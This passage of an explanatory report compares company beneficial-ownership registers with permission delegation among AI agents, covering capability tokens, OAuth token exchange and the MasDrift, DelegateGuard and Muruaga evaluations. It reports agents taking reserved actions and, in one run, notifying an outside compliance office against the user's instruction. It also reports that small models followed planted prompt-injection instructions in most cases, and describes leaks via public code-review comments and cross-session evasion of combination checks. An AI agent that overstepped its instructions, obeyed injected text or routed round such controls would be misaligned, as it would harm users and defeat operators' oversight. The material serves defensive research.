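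A manager who gets hundreds of approval requests a day might start accepting them unread. The agent would then be making the decisions, and the manager would have become its front.

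## Ownership registers and the firms that check them

Several public registers of company ownership started out accepting every form they received without checking it.

An ownership register is an official list of the people who own or control companies. Suppose Ana holds all the shares in a roofing company, but her brother Marek gives the orders and takes the profits. An honest entry in the register would name Marek. The company could keep his name off the list by being a kind of company that doesn't have to file, by inventing an owner and hoping that nobody checks, or by naming Ana, who is a real person with a passport. Requiring more kinds of companies to file would catch the exempt company, and an identity check would catch the invented owner, but neither would do much to stop the company from naming Ana instead of Marek.

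### How a register works

In most countries, the company finds out who owns or controls it through its shareholders, then files the entry in the register. U4, an anti-corruption research centre, reviewed the early registers in about 2020. It reports that campaigners want each entry to give the owner's full name, date of birth, tax or identity number, address, nationality, country of residence and means of control.

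Countries differ on who may search their ownership registers. Anyone can search the British register. Liechtenstein opened its register to law enforcement and to outsiders with a legitimate interest. Panama allows access only to officials, registered companies and the agents who supply the entries.

Penalties differ too. Slovakia, which started a register for public contractors in 2015, can fine a company up to €1 million and bar it from public contracts for up to three years. The ban would probably worry Ana more than the fine, because her company exists to win a city contract.

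Some early registers had trouble getting entities to file. In Luxembourg, 47% of the affected companies and other entities filed on time, and the government gave the rest three more months. Three years after Ukraine began requiring companies to file, only 16% had done so, and by the end of 2018 the share had risen to 20%. False entries are much harder to count than missing ones, because recognising them requires knowing the correct information.

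### Invented owners on the British register

In 2016, the UK became the first country to open a register of beneficial owners to the public. British companies must report their "people with significant control", who need not own shares. Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026) gives, as an example of such a person, a relative who no longer runs a family business but still approves its major decisions.

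But until 2024, Companies House, the office that keeps the register, had little power to question a form that somebody had filled in properly. Filing false information was a crime, but somebody had to notice it before anyone could be prosecuted. In 2018 the campaign group Global Witness analysed the register and found more than 4,000 owners under the age of two, and five people who supposedly controlled more than 6,000 companies between them. A computer can find entries this absurd but can't find a plausible false name the same way, so nobody knew how much of the register was wrong.

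The first person convicted of filing false company information in the UK was Kevin Brewer, a businessman who had registered a company and listed Vince Cable, then the business secretary, as a director. Brewer said he wanted to show how easy it was. In 2018 a court ordered him to pay more than £12,000 in fines and costs. The case gives little reassurance that false filings would be detected, because Brewer had told Cable what he had done.

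Companies House began requiring identity checks on November 18, 2025. A new company can't register until its directors have proved who they are, and a person with significant control has 14 days after that to do the same. People can verify through the government's login service or an authorised firm. Each person gets a code, which the company uses in its filings. Existing directors and controllers had staggered deadlines over the following year.

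Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reports that around 90% of live companies have complied and the checks led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data. *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (Salvador, 2026) gives the exact figure on November 11, 2026 as 88.1%. Another 11.4% were on a route towards compliance or enforcement. Companies House had verified 12.18 million appointments by then, but someone with five directorships counts five times.

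A high completion rate doesn't mean the register is accurate. The corrections number about six for every thousand verified appointments, and some unknown share of them must be for misspelt names and old addresses. The 88.1% is also for requirements tied to each company's annual confirmation statement, in which it confirms that its details are up to date. Some controllers have a separate deadline, so the figure may be less informative about people like Marek, who control a company without being one of its directors.

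So far the penalties for skipping the check have been small. In September 2026, three directors became the first people convicted over the check in cases brought by the Insolvency Service, the agency that investigates misconduct by directors. One had taken part in board decisions and signed accounts before verifying her identity, which she did about nine months late. According to the Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026), the court fined her £166. It fined her fellow director, who had verified his own identity, £307 for knowingly letting her carry on. Including costs and surcharges, the three directors each paid between £197 and £515. A fraudster could easily afford that, though courts have also disqualified some directors after referrals from Companies House.

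### Foreign companies that own British property

Parliament created a second register in 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine, for overseas companies that own land or buildings in the UK. From the start, these companies have had to name their beneficial owners, and a regulated British professional has had to verify the details before they go on the register. A company that fails to register will normally find it very hard to sell its property.

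Even so, a 2023 study by Arun Advani and colleagues at the University of Warwick and the London School of Economics found that essential information about the owners was missing or closed to the public for about seven in ten properties held through overseas companies. Most of these gaps came from the design of the law, not from companies breaking it.

Trusts were a large part of the problem. The public entry could name a professional trustee, while the beneficiaries' details went into a confidential file. The government has since let outsiders apply to see some of this information.

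Another gap in the 2022 Act was that overseas companies had to disclose who controlled them, but not whom they were holding property for. A Jersey firm that owned a London flat on behalf of a client could truthfully name its own partners without the client appearing on the register. Checking the partners' passports more carefully would not have revealed the client.

### The European ruling against public access

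In 2018 the European Union told its members to open their company ownership registers to the public by January 10, 2020. Only five countries, including Luxembourg, met the deadline, according to a Global Witness count that U4 cites.

A Luxembourg company and a businessman then challenged the publication of their details. The businessman argued that it exposed him and his family to fraud, kidnapping and blackmail. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that opening the registers to everybody seriously interfered with the rights to private life and data protection, and that the EU had not shown this interference to be strictly necessary. Several countries, including Luxembourg and the Netherlands, closed their registers to the public within days.

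The judges accepted that journalists and civil society groups working against money laundering have a legitimate interest in the information, as do people who might do business with a company. But readers who have to apply for access can't browse the register, and browsing is how Global Witness found the infant owners in Britain. Requiring an application also lets officials in one country delay a reporter in another.

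New EU legislation adopted in 2024 is meant to settle this. It presumes that journalists and civil society groups have a legitimate interest, so they shouldn't have to prove it for each company. Member states had until July 10, 2026 to put the access rules into national law, and most of the rest applies from July 10, 2027. The bodies that run the registers will then have to verify what companies file, and they will be able to inspect a company's premises. Nominees will have to disclose whom they act for. Somebody like Ana should be asked this, but the rule still relies on her to answer honestly.

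### What investigators have found in registers

The best evidence that registers help comes from individual cases. In 2021 the French newspaper *Le Monde* and its partners copied the whole Luxembourg register, which closed after the court ruling, and searched it by owner instead of by company. They traced companies to politicians, celebrities and people suspected of links to the Italian mafia.

Slovakia's register had a greater effect. Andrej Babiš, then the Czech prime minister, had moved his agricultural group, Agrofert, into trust funds in 2017, but the register still named him as the beneficial owner of the group's Slovak companies. Transparency International, the anti-corruption organisation, used the entry in a complaint about Agrofert's EU subsidies. European Commission auditors later concluded that Babiš had a conflict of interest.

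The Slovak entry named the person behind the legal owner, which registers often fail to do. Slovak law is probably part of the reason. It requires a lawyer, accountant or other professional to verify each entry, and that professional can be fined if the entry is false, so someone other than the company has a reason to investigate.

It is much harder to say how many crimes registers solve or prevent. U4 cites a British Treasury estimate from 2002, updated in 2013, that a register would save police time worth twice the combined cost of running it and filing the entries. This was a forecast, since the British register had not opened by 2013. Companies House cites a newer projection that verifying every identity would be worth £210 million to £400 million a year in better transparency. U4 describes the evidence on how well registers work as limited.

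### The United States stops collecting names

American states have long let people set up companies without saying who owns them. Congress tried to change this with the Corporate Transparency Act, which became law on January 1, 2021. It required companies to report their owners to a confidential database at the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau. About 32 million companies had to file, according to *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* (Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, 2026).

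The duty to file took effect in January 2024, but federal courts blocked it, unblocked it and blocked it again over the following winter. In March 2025 the Treasury said it would not enforce the law against American companies, then exempted them through an interim rule. A final rule in August 2026 made the exemption permanent. About 20,000 companies still have to file, roughly one in 1,600 of those originally covered.

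Under the rule, a company's reporting duties depend on where it was formed. A company formed in Panama that registers to do business in Delaware must name its foreign owners. If the same owners form a new company in Delaware instead, they don't have to report anything. A foreign company whose owners are all American has to file but names no owners. Somebody who wants to hide behind a company can therefore learn from the exemption which kind to choose.

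The Act lets the Treasury secretary exempt a class of companies if reports from them would neither serve the public interest nor be "highly useful" to law enforcement. The attorney general and the secretary of homeland security must agree in writing, and both did. FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025) justifies the exemption on the grounds that most American companies that had to file are small and honest, and cites the bureau's earlier estimate that filing would cost them $21.7 billion in labour in the first year. It also argues that foreign companies are riskier and that banks would still ask American companies about their owners.

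The cost for a single company was usually modest. PPC Land's *FinCEN drops US ownership filings cutting 9bn a year in compliance costs* (2026) reports FinCEN's estimates of about $82 for the simplest first report and $2,593 for the most complex. But across millions of companies, FinCEN estimates that dropping the filings saves about $9 billion a year. Venable's *FinCEN Finalizes a "Permanent" Corporate Transparency Act Rule* (2026) quotes the Treasury's admission that it had earlier been "inadequately appreciative of business burden".

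Critics reply that an exemption this large amounts to a repeal. Transparency International U.S.'s *TI US Comment on CTA IFR* (2025) notes that the Act expressly covers domestic companies as well as foreign ones. On October 27, 2026, twenty states and the District of Columbia sued to overturn the exemption. They argue that it frees more than 99.9% of the companies that originally had to report, according to The Dispute Index's *21 states sue over Treasury rule ending U.S. company ownership reports* (2026). Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Trump Administration’s Gift to Fraudsters and Tax Cheats* (2026) says the exemption also makes it harder for state investigators to trace money.

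Transparency International U.S.'s *Treasury Rule Enables Drug Cartels and Corrupt Officials to Launder Money* (2026) describes how the Zheng drug-trafficking organisation used front companies in Massachusetts to receive, repackage and send out fentanyl. The case is a fair answer to the claim that the danger is mainly foreign, because it shows that serious criminals use American companies. It doesn't show that the traffickers would have reported their owners truthfully, or that anyone would have caught them sooner if they had.

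FinCEN's evidence on foreign companies also looks weak. The agency cites a FATF finding that most of the shell-company cases FATF studied included a company in a foreign jurisdiction. But those cases came from many countries, and a Delaware company would presumably count as foreign in a case from outside the United States. The finding therefore shows that criminals often use companies from other countries, not that American companies are safe.

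The main question is whether the database's benefits were worth $9 billion a year, and neither side has good numbers on that. FinCEN conceded that its estimates of the information's value were "partially speculative" and that it had not yet been able to do a robust analysis. The database had hardly been used when the Treasury gave it up. It was reasonable to worry about the cost, but odd to conclude so early that the information would not be highly useful.

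### Deleting the names already filed

According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), FinCEN also plans to delete information companies have already reported about anyone it reasonably believes to be a U.S. person, for example because the entry is linked to an American passport. Bisanz and colleagues explain that FinCEN expects to delete this information all at once and to keep anything filed after February 10, 2027.

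Cost is a weak argument for deleting the data. Companies had already paid to file these reports, and FinCEN could have stopped asking for updates without destroying anything. Privacy is the better argument, since a database of people's home addresses and identity documents can leak. NFIB's *Major Win for Main Street* (2025), a statement from a small-business lobby, calls the reporting rule invasive and unconstitutional and welcomes the promise to destroy the data.

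Deletion is also much harder to reverse than an exemption. A later administration could order companies to file again, but investigators would have lost the record of who owned what in 2024. The states have asked the court to stop the deletion while their case is pending, arguing that it breaks federal record-keeping rules. It was unclear whether FinCEN had already begun deleting records, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026).

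Opponents of the Act wanted the Supreme Court to strike it down. CPA Practice Advisor's *FinCEN Permanently Nixes Beneficial Ownership Reporting* reports that the National Small Business Association had called such a ruling the only sure way to keep the policy from coming back. MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court* (2026) reports that the Court declined to hear two challenges in October 2026. The Act therefore remains law, though it now applies to almost no one.

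### Experiments on firms that sell companies

The American exemption relies on banks to find out who owns a company. Other countries also leave much of the checking to private firms, including the ones that set up companies for a fee. These firms are supposed to ask customers for proof of identity. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether they do, and described the results in *Global Shell Games* (2014).

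The researchers posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company. They sent more than 7,400 emails with randomly assigned wording to more than 3,700 firms in over 180 countries. In the basic version, the customer came from a rich country with little corruption. In other versions, the customer came from a country associated with corruption and worked in government procurement, or from a country associated with terrorism and worked for charities. Some emails mentioned the international rules on identification, and some offered to pay extra for confidentiality. Because the wording was random, differences in the replies should be due to the wording rather than the kind of firm.

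Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, such as a certified copy of a passport, and 22% did not ask for any identity document. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Telling a firm about the rules didn't make it more likely to follow them, even when the email mentioned penalties. Firms asked for certified documents far less often when the customer offered extra money.

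The results call for some caution because many firms never replied, and silence might mean a refusal, a spam filter or a lack of interest. The researchers generally stopped before buying anything, so some firms might have asked for a passport later. The emails are about 15 years old, and many countries have tightened their rules since. The finding about reminders is still useful because it suggests that the firms weren't simply ignorant of their duties. They had customers to win and little reason to expect an inspection.

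This matters for the new British checks because authorised firms, as well as the government, can verify people's identities. Some of these firms also sell companies. They now need authorisation and can lose it, so they risk more than the firms in the experiment did. But Companies House's first-year figures don't measure how well the firms check identities. It could find out by sending them its own test customers.

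The same method would also work for a marketplace where agents hire people. A researcher could send similar jobs from accounts that differ only in how suspicious the customer looks, and count how often the platform or the worker asks who the job is for.

### What banks check

Banks have more at stake than company sellers, because regulators inspect them and can impose very large fines. For a second global experiment, *Banking Bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman set up real shell companies with different risk profiles and used them to ask banks for accounts. The banks' responses varied rather little with how risky the company looked, although under international standards banks should look harder at riskier customers.

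American banks must identify the owners of the companies that open accounts with them. FinCEN recently eased this rule, and banks can now check when a company first becomes a customer instead of each time it opens an account, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN Eases Beneficial Ownership Verification Requirements*. They must check again if they learn something that casts doubt on the earlier answer. The change is sensible for a shop that opens a second savings account, especially since American banks open 140 million to 160 million accounts a year. But if a company changes hands after its first check, the bank may not ask about its owners again for a long time.

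FinCEN adopted a rule requiring reports when a company or trust acquired a home without a loan from a financial institution. The rule took effect on March 1, 2026, but a federal court in Texas soon struck it down nationwide, according to Dinsmore's *Texas Federal Court Vacates Nationwide Real Estate Reporting Rule*. An American company that buys a house outright may therefore not have to report its owners to the register or answer a lender's questions, although the money usually has to come from an account somewhere.

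Online platforms also check business customers, usually from documents. PPC Land reports that Google asks some advertisers for registration details and information about their business. These checks generally identify the company but not the person behind it. A banned advertiser could return through a new company, and Google would have to work out that the same person owns both. An ownership register could show this directly, but the American one was never open to platforms.

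### Nominees who pass every check

Ana would pass nearly all of these checks. Her passport is real, her face matches it, and she owns every share. British officials would verify her, a company seller would accept her documents, and a bank would record her as the beneficial owner. Each check would further confirm that she exists, which nobody doubted, but none of them would require Marek to show his passport.

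Verification might even make Ana more useful to him. Before the British checks, a company could list an invented person for free. Now it needs a real person, and Ana's verified entry will look more trustworthy to the city than an unverified entry did. The checks are still an improvement, because real people cost money, can change their minds and can tell the police what they know. Somebody who fronts for forty companies under one verified identity is also easier to spot than forty invented owners.

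To trace the company's ownership from Ana to Marek, somebody has to look at what happens after the company files its entry. A register holds only what the company reported on one day, but a bank has years of payment records, which can show that the profits go to Marek's account each month or that Marek paid the company's first bills. The Slovak professional who has to sign for an entry has a reason to ask for such records, while an office that only compares a face with a passport does not.

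## Permissions that stay attached as work is handed on

A software permission, unlike an entry in an ownership register, can travel with a task from one agent to the next, and a program can check it at each use. Programmers found they needed this long before AI agents existed.

### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging notes. The operating system let the compiler write to its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Tymshare's billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file to receive the debugging notes, and the compiler overwrote the records.

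The customer had no permission to change the billing file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy. The compiler had authority from both the customer and the company but could not indicate which one it was using for a particular step.

The obvious repairs didn't work. Blocking the compiler from writing to the billing file would still leave the other sensitive files in the directory exposed. Blocking it from writing anywhere in the directory would also block people with a legitimate reason to use that directory. Tymshare added a command for choosing between the compiler's two authorities, but some programs needed more than two.

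Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. A customer who wants debugging notes has to give the compiler a capability for the file that will receive them. A customer without a capability for the billing file can't give the compiler one.

A finance subagent with its own payment login is in much the same position as the compiler. The lead agent can't issue payments, but it can ask the subagent to "complete the batch", and the payment system will accept the subagent's login. If the subagent instead had to use a permission passed along with the request, the lead agent couldn't trigger the payments this way, because it has no payment permission to pass on.

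### One token, three handoffs

A capability token is a signed record of what its holder may do. A service that receives one checks the signature and the limits before acting. Each holder can pass on a token only with the same permissions or fewer, a rule called attenuation.

Suppose the finance department's software issues a token for this week's supplier invoices. The holder may read the payment queue, purchase orders and delivery records, and may draft a batch of payments. To issue the batch, the holder must present the manager's signed approval of that exact batch. The token expires on Friday evening and can be handed on two more times.

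| Handoff | Token received | What the recipient may do with the token | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department to lead agent | Everything above | Add limits and pass it on | The department allowed this work |
| Lead agent to supervising subagent | Overseas suppliers only, no issuing | Add limits and pass it on once more, but not restore issuing | Its permission comes from the department's grant |
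| Supervising subagent to worker | One supplier, drafting only, for ten minutes | Use it, but not pass it on or remove a limit | The same, for this one draft |

If the worker has the payment function among its tools and calls it, the payment system rejects the call. This happens whether the supervising subagent mentioned the limit or forwarded a blank message, as happened with the pupil's immunisation record in MasDrift.

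Neither subagent can issue the batch even after the manager approves it, because the approval doesn't widen a narrowed token. The lead agent can issue it by presenting its own token along with the approval. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a single-use approval containing a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the action and its details. If somebody changes an account number after the manager approves, the hash no longer matches.

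Macaroons, an existing token format, prevent recipients from removing limits. They use a keyed hash function *H*, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The department has a secret key *K*. It writes the grant *g*, computes *s*₀ = *H*(*K*, *g*), and gives both *g* and *s*₀ to the lead agent. To add a limit *c*₁, the lead agent computes *s*₁ = *H*(*s*₀, *c*₁). It gives *g*, *c*₁ and *s*₁ to the supervising subagent but keeps *s*₀ to itself. The subagent adds *c*₂ in the same way and gives the worker *s*₂ = *H*(*s*₁, *c*₂).

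The payment system has *K*, so it can recompute the whole series and compare the result with *s*₂. To drop *c*₂, the worker would have to present *s*₁, which it never received and can't compute from *s*₂.

The drawback is that any service that checks a macaroon needs the secret key, as Asor (2026) notes in *Agent Delegation Chain*, a proposed internet standard. With that key, the service could also issue its own tokens. This may be acceptable inside one company, but the finance department would be unlikely to give its key to every supplier. Public-key signatures avoid the problem because a service can check them without being able to produce them. Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, proposes a format in which any service with the original issuer's public key can check the whole chain without contacting anyone.

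Niyikiza's tokens can restrict the details of a call as well as which tool is used. In one MasDrift run, a user asked for a draft of an audit's findings to review before anyone outside was told. Three agents notified an external compliance office anyway. One sent only the draft's reference number, while the other two included findings in the message. A rule that checks only the tool's name can't distinguish between these calls.

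The token proves where a permission came from, but not that the worker read the invoices before drafting the payment. A thief who copies a token can also use it, unless the service requires the holder to prove its identity with a private key. If a service checks tokens without contacting the issuer, it will still accept a token after the manager has cancelled the task, until the token expires. Short lifetimes, such as the worker's ten minutes, limit the damage.

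### What OAuth token exchange leaves out

Many companies already use OAuth, a standard that lets a program act on a user's account without the user's password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020) specifies an extension that lets a program trade the token it received for one that works at the next service.

The new token may identify only the manager, in which case the payment system can't distinguish the agent from him. The standard calls this impersonation. Under what it calls delegation, the token identifies both the manager and the agent now acting for him. It can also record the whole delegation chain, with each earlier agent nested inside the next.

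But when the payment system decides whether to grant access, it must consider only the token's main contents and the current agent. Earlier agents in the chain are "informational only", so a company couldn't use this record as the basis for refusing any payment request that had passed through an outside agent.

The standard suggests giving tokens narrow permissions and short lifetimes but doesn't require each new token to be narrower than the last. Cancelling the original token doesn't automatically cancel the tokens that agents obtained with it. The standard also doesn't require checking that the manager's token and the agent's token come from the same task, so a dishonest intermediary might be able to combine two unrelated tokens and obtain a record of a handoff that never happened.

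*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes shared rules for extending and checking the chain. In the stronger versions, each agent signs its own step. A company could show the next service the full chain, part of it or only the current agent, since it may not want outsiders to learn how it organises its work. The proposal doesn't cover whether a payment is allowed under the company's own rules. *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026), a later version of the earlier proposal, would have services check that authority never grows from one handoff to the next. As of early December 2026, all of these proposals are drafts, not standards.

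Ibrahim and Li (2026) raise a more basic objection to OAuth in *Overlaying Governance*. A token's contents are fixed when the server issues it, but agents may take actions that nobody thought to list. Ibrahim and Li would treat delegation more like a contract whose conditions a program checks at every request. For example, an employee might let an agent read her email only while it runs inside the company's network.

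### Back to the request, or down the chain

A token can carry a limit reliably, but someone has to write the limit first. Xu and colleagues compared two ways of writing limits on MasDrift. In both, a separate AI agent reads the user's request and the list of tools, then writes one rule for each tool. The rule gives the permitted scope and says whether use is allowed now, allowed after approval, or never allowed.

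When an agent calls a tool, the defence gives the call two scores. The scope score is 0 if the call fits the rule, 1 if that is unclear and 2 if it doesn't fit. The stage score is 0, 1 or 2, depending on which of the three stages the call belongs to. The defence then acts on the higher score, allowing the call at 0, asking the user at 1 and refusing at 2. Drafting the supplier batch scores 0 on both, so it goes ahead. Issuing the batch scores 0 for scope but 1 for stage because it needs approval, so the defence asks the manager.

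Xu and colleagues' "Source" defence keeps these rules outside the team of agents and checks every call against them. "Chain" instead passes the rules along with the task, and each delegating agent may narrow them for the next agent but not widen them.

The table shows averages over all the networks and trees.

| Team | Tasks with a reserved action, before and after Source | Change in completion with Source, points | Change in completion with Chain, points |
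|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.5% to 5.1% | +0.7 | −6.5 |
| Qwen | 8.6% to 3.1% | −1.9 | −29.3 |
| Nano | 5.2% to 2.0% | +1.1 | −5.0 |
| Gemini | 7.2% to 5.2% | −4.1 | −11.4 |
| Sol | 0.6% to 0.4% | −1.2 | −8.0 |
| Sol leading, Nano working | 12.5% to 2.0% | −4.5 | −36.3 |

Source reduced unauthorised actions in every configuration and lowered completion by 1.6 points overall. Chain brought unauthorised actions down to 0.2% or less, but on Qwen it blocked more than half of the calls that agents made for required steps. Source never blocked more than 3.5% of such calls. Source also increased the agents' token use by 7% to 19%, compared with 16% to 42% for Chain.

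Xu and colleagues explain that an agent delegating a task can't foresee what later agents will need, so it narrows their permissions too far. A supervisor might decide that drafting payments doesn't require the delivery records, and the worker then can't check whether the goods arrived. Later agents can't correct the mistake, because nobody may widen the permissions. If each handoff had a 10% chance of removing a necessary permission, three handoffs would remove at least one in about 27% of tasks.

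Source's remaining unauthorised actions occurred in runs where the software automatically approved every request for confirmation, as a manager who never reads them might. When Xu and colleagues replayed the runs with every confirmation refused, unauthorised actions fell to 0.1% of tasks or less. Completion fell by at most about one more point, except in the all-Sol team, where it fell by almost six. A manager who reads the requests would get a result between these two, so much of Source's value depends on the person who answers them.

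These results suggest that it is better to check an act against the original instruction than to rely on each agent to pass the right limits to the next. The manager's request is a single message, and the operator's software can store it where no agent can rewrite it. A bank investigating a chain of companies rarely has a comparable record and usually has to examine the companies one at a time.

But Source has advantages in this test that it may not have elsewhere. Every request in MasDrift states its limits, and nobody tries to deceive the agent that writes the rules. A manager who types "sort out the suppliers" gives that agent very little from which to write rules. A payment service at another company may not be allowed to read the manager's request, so it would need a signed token with the relevant limits.

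Chain's failure is only weak evidence against such tokens, because language models narrowed the rules in Chain. Ordinary software could instead copy the original rules into a token and narrow them only in ways the operator had chosen in advance.

### DelegateGuard

In *DelegateGuard*, Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026) built a system closer to this. It takes the initial permissions from a template for each type of task, and a program outside the language models checks every action that moves data. Each permission lists its holder, purpose, types of data, operations, destinations and the number of further handoffs allowed. When an agent delegates, none of these may become broader and the number of handoffs must fall. Cancelling a permission also cancels every permission that came from it. So if the manager cancels the supplier batch, a subagent waiting in a queue can't send it an hour later.

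The researchers tested five office workflows, including email, contracts and code review, with malicious instructions planted in what the agents read. They used two small open models. One tried to do what the attacker wanted in 42 of 45 cases, and the other in 44. DelegateGuard blocked every attempt. This result doesn't depend on the model's judgement, and it is unsurprising because each attack asked for something outside the agent's permissions. Tran-Truong and colleagues describe a similar check with scripted attacks as a test that the program follows its specification.

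They then ran 90 longer conversations, half with attacks, in which agents could revise a plan after a refusal. Without protection, data leaked in 38 of the 45 attacked runs. With DelegateGuard it leaked in 9, and the agents still completed all 45 tasks in the runs without attacks. Each check took one or two microseconds, not counting delays elsewhere in the system.

All nine leaks came from code review, where the agent had permission to post comments that outsiders could read, so a compromised agent could put the secret in a comment. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that any system that ignores what messages contain must allow such a comment if it allows harmless ones, because it has no way to distinguish them. In a related test, a filter that read the messages stopped every leak but let only 20% of the legitimate tasks finish.

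In the same test, no more data leaked with a simple list of approved destinations than with DelegateGuard. But in ten other cases, an agent tried to send the wrong data to an approved destination or to act after its task had been cancelled. The list allowed all ten, and DelegateGuard blocked them.

Its protection also depends on the initial grant. When the researchers added one unnecessary outside destination to that grant "for convenience", 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. Every later permission was properly narrower than the one before it, but the initial grant was too broad.

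### Combinations of permitted steps

Suppose an agent is allowed to update suppliers' bank details and issue approved payments. Each permission is reasonable by itself, but together they let the agent send an approved payment to the wrong account. Companies often assign these duties to different employees for this reason. Checking each call separately would miss the problem.

Muruaga's Agentic Principal Chain keeps a record of the types of action that agents have taken during a session and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden pair. A permission has four parts: resources *R*, action types *A*, classes of data *D* and forbidden pairs *X*. At a handoff, the system combines the sender's permission with the one for the recipient's role:

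(*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

The recipient gets only the resources, actions and data that appear in both permissions, and must obey every prohibition in either one. The system also forbids certain pairs of actions, but some schemes avoid all of these pairs, for example by copying a confidential document into another file before sending it to a colleague. The system therefore also has a list of longer forbidden sequences.

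Before each call, the system makes six checks. It confirms the caller's identity and checks that the action is within the caller's permissions, budgets and rules on combinations. It also checks that the request belongs to the current task, that any necessary approval is valid, that the log is working and that the action fits the purpose the user declared at the start. The system counts use against the budgets across the whole session, so in one test it refused a third transfer when the limit was two. A similar running total in dollars would catch the agent that gives three subagents $8,000 each to pay the same supplier.

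Muruaga evaluated the system on 3,154 test instances, some of which overlap. In one set, the system blocked all 544 attempts to steal data by combining steps. In another, he simulated a fully compromised model by inserting the attacker's call after the agent's first legitimate one. Without protection, attempts to send data or money out succeeded 75% to 100% of the time, and with the system none did. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for attacks that altered things like calendars and scheduled payments.

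The checks took at most 0.24 milliseconds in 99% of cases, on an idle laptop with no network delay. The much larger drawback was that agents completed fewer tasks. Across 949 tests of ordinary tasks under attack, the completion rate fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused everything that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person gave the approvals. The drop was larger for banking tasks, where completion fell from 68.8% to 50.0% without approvals and to 58.8% with them.

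Muruaga also proves that agents can't bring about a forbidden outcome if every such outcome requires a pair on the list. This is true almost by definition, and the hard part is writing the list. When he removed one pair, 39.9% of the data-stealing attacks succeeded. He wrote the lists for these benchmarks, so a company with less predictable risks should expect worse results.

It is also unclear how much the rule on combinations contributed. When Muruaga compared his system with Progent, which applies hand-written rules to individual tool calls, both blocked every attack, and Progent's agents completed slightly more tasks. Combinations can still matter, but these tests don't show that his approach protects better than good rules for single calls.

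### What agent frameworks enforce

Developers usually build teams of agents with a framework, software that runs the agents and passes messages between them. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) compares three popular frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, against eight requirements. Authority should be traceable to a human and should never grow at a handoff. Credentials should work only for their rightful holder, expire quickly, change regularly and stop working throughout the chain when somebody revokes them. The other two requirements are a tamper-evident log and decisions made outside the language model.

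By default, the three frameworks met none of the eight. MCP, the standard for connecting agents to tools, did somewhat better. Its authorisation rules provide for short-lived tokens and restrict each token to a particular server, but they don't narrow authority as it passes from one agent to the next.

Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product for this purpose, so they have an interest in finding a gap. They ran a scripted agent only on LangGraph. They inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the specification for MCP. Their finding is about defaults, and a careful developer can add the missing controls. Still, they report that an independent audit reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph, and they cite a survey of 7,973 live MCP servers, over 40% of which offered tools without checking who was calling.

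The large cloud platforms provide more. According to Surapani and colleagues, Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's services can restrict which kinds of tools an agent may use. But the agent's credential doesn't record which user's task justifies a call. In the supplier example, such a platform could keep an agent out of the payment system altogether, but couldn't check whether a payment was part of the batch the manager approved.

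Dantuluri and Sundi wrote a program of about 160 lines that issues and checks narrowing tokens, to show that the missing pieces fit together. In 2,000 simulated cases, a compromised subagent could take 1.5 of 8,100 actions on average, compared with all of them when agents shared one broad credential. The gap is that large mostly because the researchers made the tasks small. The program also rejected all 200,000 forged tokens they tried. They haven't yet connected it to any of the frameworks or tested it with a real language model, so there is little evidence about how it performs in ordinary use.

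### Where the checks run out

A token restricts an agent only at services that check it. If the supplier's collections agent already has authority to debit the company's account, the bank will process the debit without asking for a token. Surapani and colleagues describe a general trade-off: a check close to the model has more information about the task but is easier to bypass than a check at the bank, which may reveal only whose credential arrived. Tran-Truong and colleagues propose sending every tool call, message and stored note through the same check and blocking other network connections. An operator can do this on its own computers, but not on the supplier's.

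The scheme also doesn't cover a hired bookkeeper, because the bank accepts her own login. The manager would need a control at the bank, such as a rule that every payment needs his approval, whoever requests it.

In the hardest cases, every step is permitted and the harm comes from combining the results. An assistant with access to someone's calendar, location, email and contacts may infer a relationship that none of these reveals alone. Surapani and colleagues compare this to an old problem with statistical databases, in which a series of harmless queries can expose one person's record. They list possible remedies, such as limiting the number of queries and requiring human approval for sensitive conclusions, but consider none of them settled.

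Muruaga's list of forbidden combinations helps only within one session. In his tests, an attacker evaded it by reading a document in one session and sending it in another. An agent that hires five people to report on different parts of someone's day could likewise have a valid token for each errand, and a token for a single errand need not identify the operator.

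## Registering AI agents under a named owner

A token can prove that an agent has permission to do a task without revealing who sent the agent. Several groups of researchers want to give agents identifiers, or enter them in a register, so that a bank or a marketplace could find out who sent them. These schemes could fail in the same ways company registers have, many of which exempted whole classes of companies, accepted names without checking them, or listed nominees like Ana as owners.

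### What an identifier would contain

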